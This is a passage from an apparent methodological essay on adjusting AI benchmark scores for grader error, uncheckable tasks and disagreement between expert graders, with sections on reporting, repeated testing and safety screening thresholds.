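| Partly specified, passed | 30% | 78% | 34 | 30 |
| Partly specified, failed | 10% | 6% | 6 | 10 |
| Judgement | 30% | 40% | 40 | 35 |

Either split gives a margin of error of about 7 points for overall success. The split in the last column is safer because the guesses may be wrong. Three failures are too few to show whether flawed tests are rejecting many good solutions.

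Using all 100 checks on benchmark attempts would measure the benchmark's contribution to within about 4 points, but it would not narrow the 30-point range for judgement tasks.

The best split depends on how long each kind of task takes. If a judgement task takes an hour to grade and a benchmark attempt takes 15 minutes, the first split takes 55 hours. In the same time, the evaluator would get a slightly better estimate by grading about 31 judgement tasks and 95 benchmark attempts.

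### When graders disagree

Even experts answering the same written questions can disagree often. For *Measuring what Matters*, two reviewers independently answered the same questions about each of 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer 76% of the time. The reviewers were classifying papers, so this is only a rough guide to how often experts would agree when judging AI work.

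At that rate, two experts would disagree about 9 or 10 of the 40 judgement tasks. This matters little if each expert accepts some tasks that the other rejects, because each might still accept 16 in total. But if the second expert rejects 10 tasks that the first accepted and agrees about the rest, the second accepts only 6, and the estimate of overall success falls from 60% to 52.5%. Evaluators should therefore report both how often the experts agree and whether one is stricter.

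Grading more tasks once is usually better than grading fewer tasks twice. With 76% agreement, 40 tasks graded once give a margin of about 15 points for success on judgement tasks, while 20 tasks graded twice give about 19. A sensible compromise is to have a second expert grade 10 of the 40. The evaluator should assign tasks to experts at random, so that a strict expert doesn't get all the tasks of one kind.

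### Reporting the results

Only 16% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. For the running example, a full report could look like this:

| Figure | Result | Work it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score | 83% | The benchmark's own mix of tasks |
| Corrected for grader error | 76% | The same mix |
| Reweighted | 68.6% | The 70% of real work that the benchmark covers |
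| Bounds without hand-graded judgement tasks | 48% to 78% | All the work |
| Estimate with 40 hand-graded judgement tasks | 60% (50% to 70%) | All the work |

The interval in the last row uses the 100 benchmark tasks from the earlier calculation. The table keeps the automated score so that readers can compare the model with others that nobody has tested by hand.

The corrected figures rest on judgement, since experts decide what counts as success and the evaluator chooses the categories and their shares. But anyone who applies the 83% to all the work is also judging that the grader is right and that the missing tasks are no harder. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for giving up a little rigour and convenience to learn more about real work.

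Stating the assumptions also lets readers change them. Someone who thinks judgement tasks are half the work, with the other two kinds in the same ratio as before, can recalculate overall success as 54%. The evaluator should publish the shares and the standard for success before running the test.

### Repeating the test

Corrections go out of date, so the evaluator should test each new model. Using the same tasks each time makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model succeeds on 16 of the 40 judgement tasks and the new one on 24, an improvement of 20 percentage points. If each model had a different random set of tasks, the margin of error would be 21 points. If both had the same tasks, and the new model succeeded on 10 that the old one failed but failed 2 that the old one had completed, the margin would be about 16 points.

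Experts' standards can change between tests too. The evaluator can detect this by mixing some of the old model's work into the new batch without telling the experts which model produced it. The evaluator should keep reused tasks private and add some new ones each time in case the old ones leak into training data.

Before building a large new benchmark, it helps to check whether models can already do its harder tasks. Burnham recommends releasing a small sample of them to find out.

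METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another way to compare model generations. METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to make the same model-training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task is fixed, developers can't withhold certain tasks from the trial. But a program can measure how fast a script runs, so the pilot doesn't show how much the newer model helps with work that only people can grade. Evaluators could use the same design for a task that experts judge.

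### When not to discount

Some capabilities are easy to verify. For example, a program can usually check whether an exploit, an attack that uses a software flaw, has worked. If only 5% of exploit-finding tasks are uncheckable, the selection gap can't be more than 5 points. Code quality also matters much less, because an attacker can use code that no maintainer would merge. It would therefore make little sense to apply METR's 24-point grading gap to an exploit benchmark.

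The benchmark may even understate the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which can't show how much harder the exploits would have to be before the model failed. Attackers can also keep trying, and a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 92% of the time.

A complete cyberattack can involve work that is harder to check, such as choosing a target and staying unnoticed, so a claim about whole attacks might still need a correction.

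Safety screening is another reason for caution about discounts. When evaluators are deciding which models need closer examination, missing a dangerous model may be much worse than examining a harmless one, so they should use the upper end of the range. In the running example, this is 70% with the hand-graded tasks and 78% without them. An employer deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised might reasonably use the lower end instead.

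*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports that researchers sometimes treat the gap between easy- and hard-to-verify tasks as evidence that an AI research intern is further away. This argument depends on how long the gap lasts, and the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests it could shrink quickly.

Forecasters have been too cautious even about checkable work. On January 14, 2026, when the leading model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March 5, the forecast already seemed to Cotra much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had also solved 14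 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now expected a horizon of over 100 hours on such tasks by the end of the year.

The January forecast included no discount for uncheckable work, and adding one would have put it even further from February's result. But the forecast looks better in light of the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. Although that horizon comes from a different set of tasks, it is close to Cotra's original median and far below the revised guess.

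Too large a discount can delay a safety response by months. Suppose a company plans to tighten security when a model's horizon reaches a certain length, but first divides every measured horizon by four. If no discount was needed, the company will act two doublings late, or about seven months at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months.
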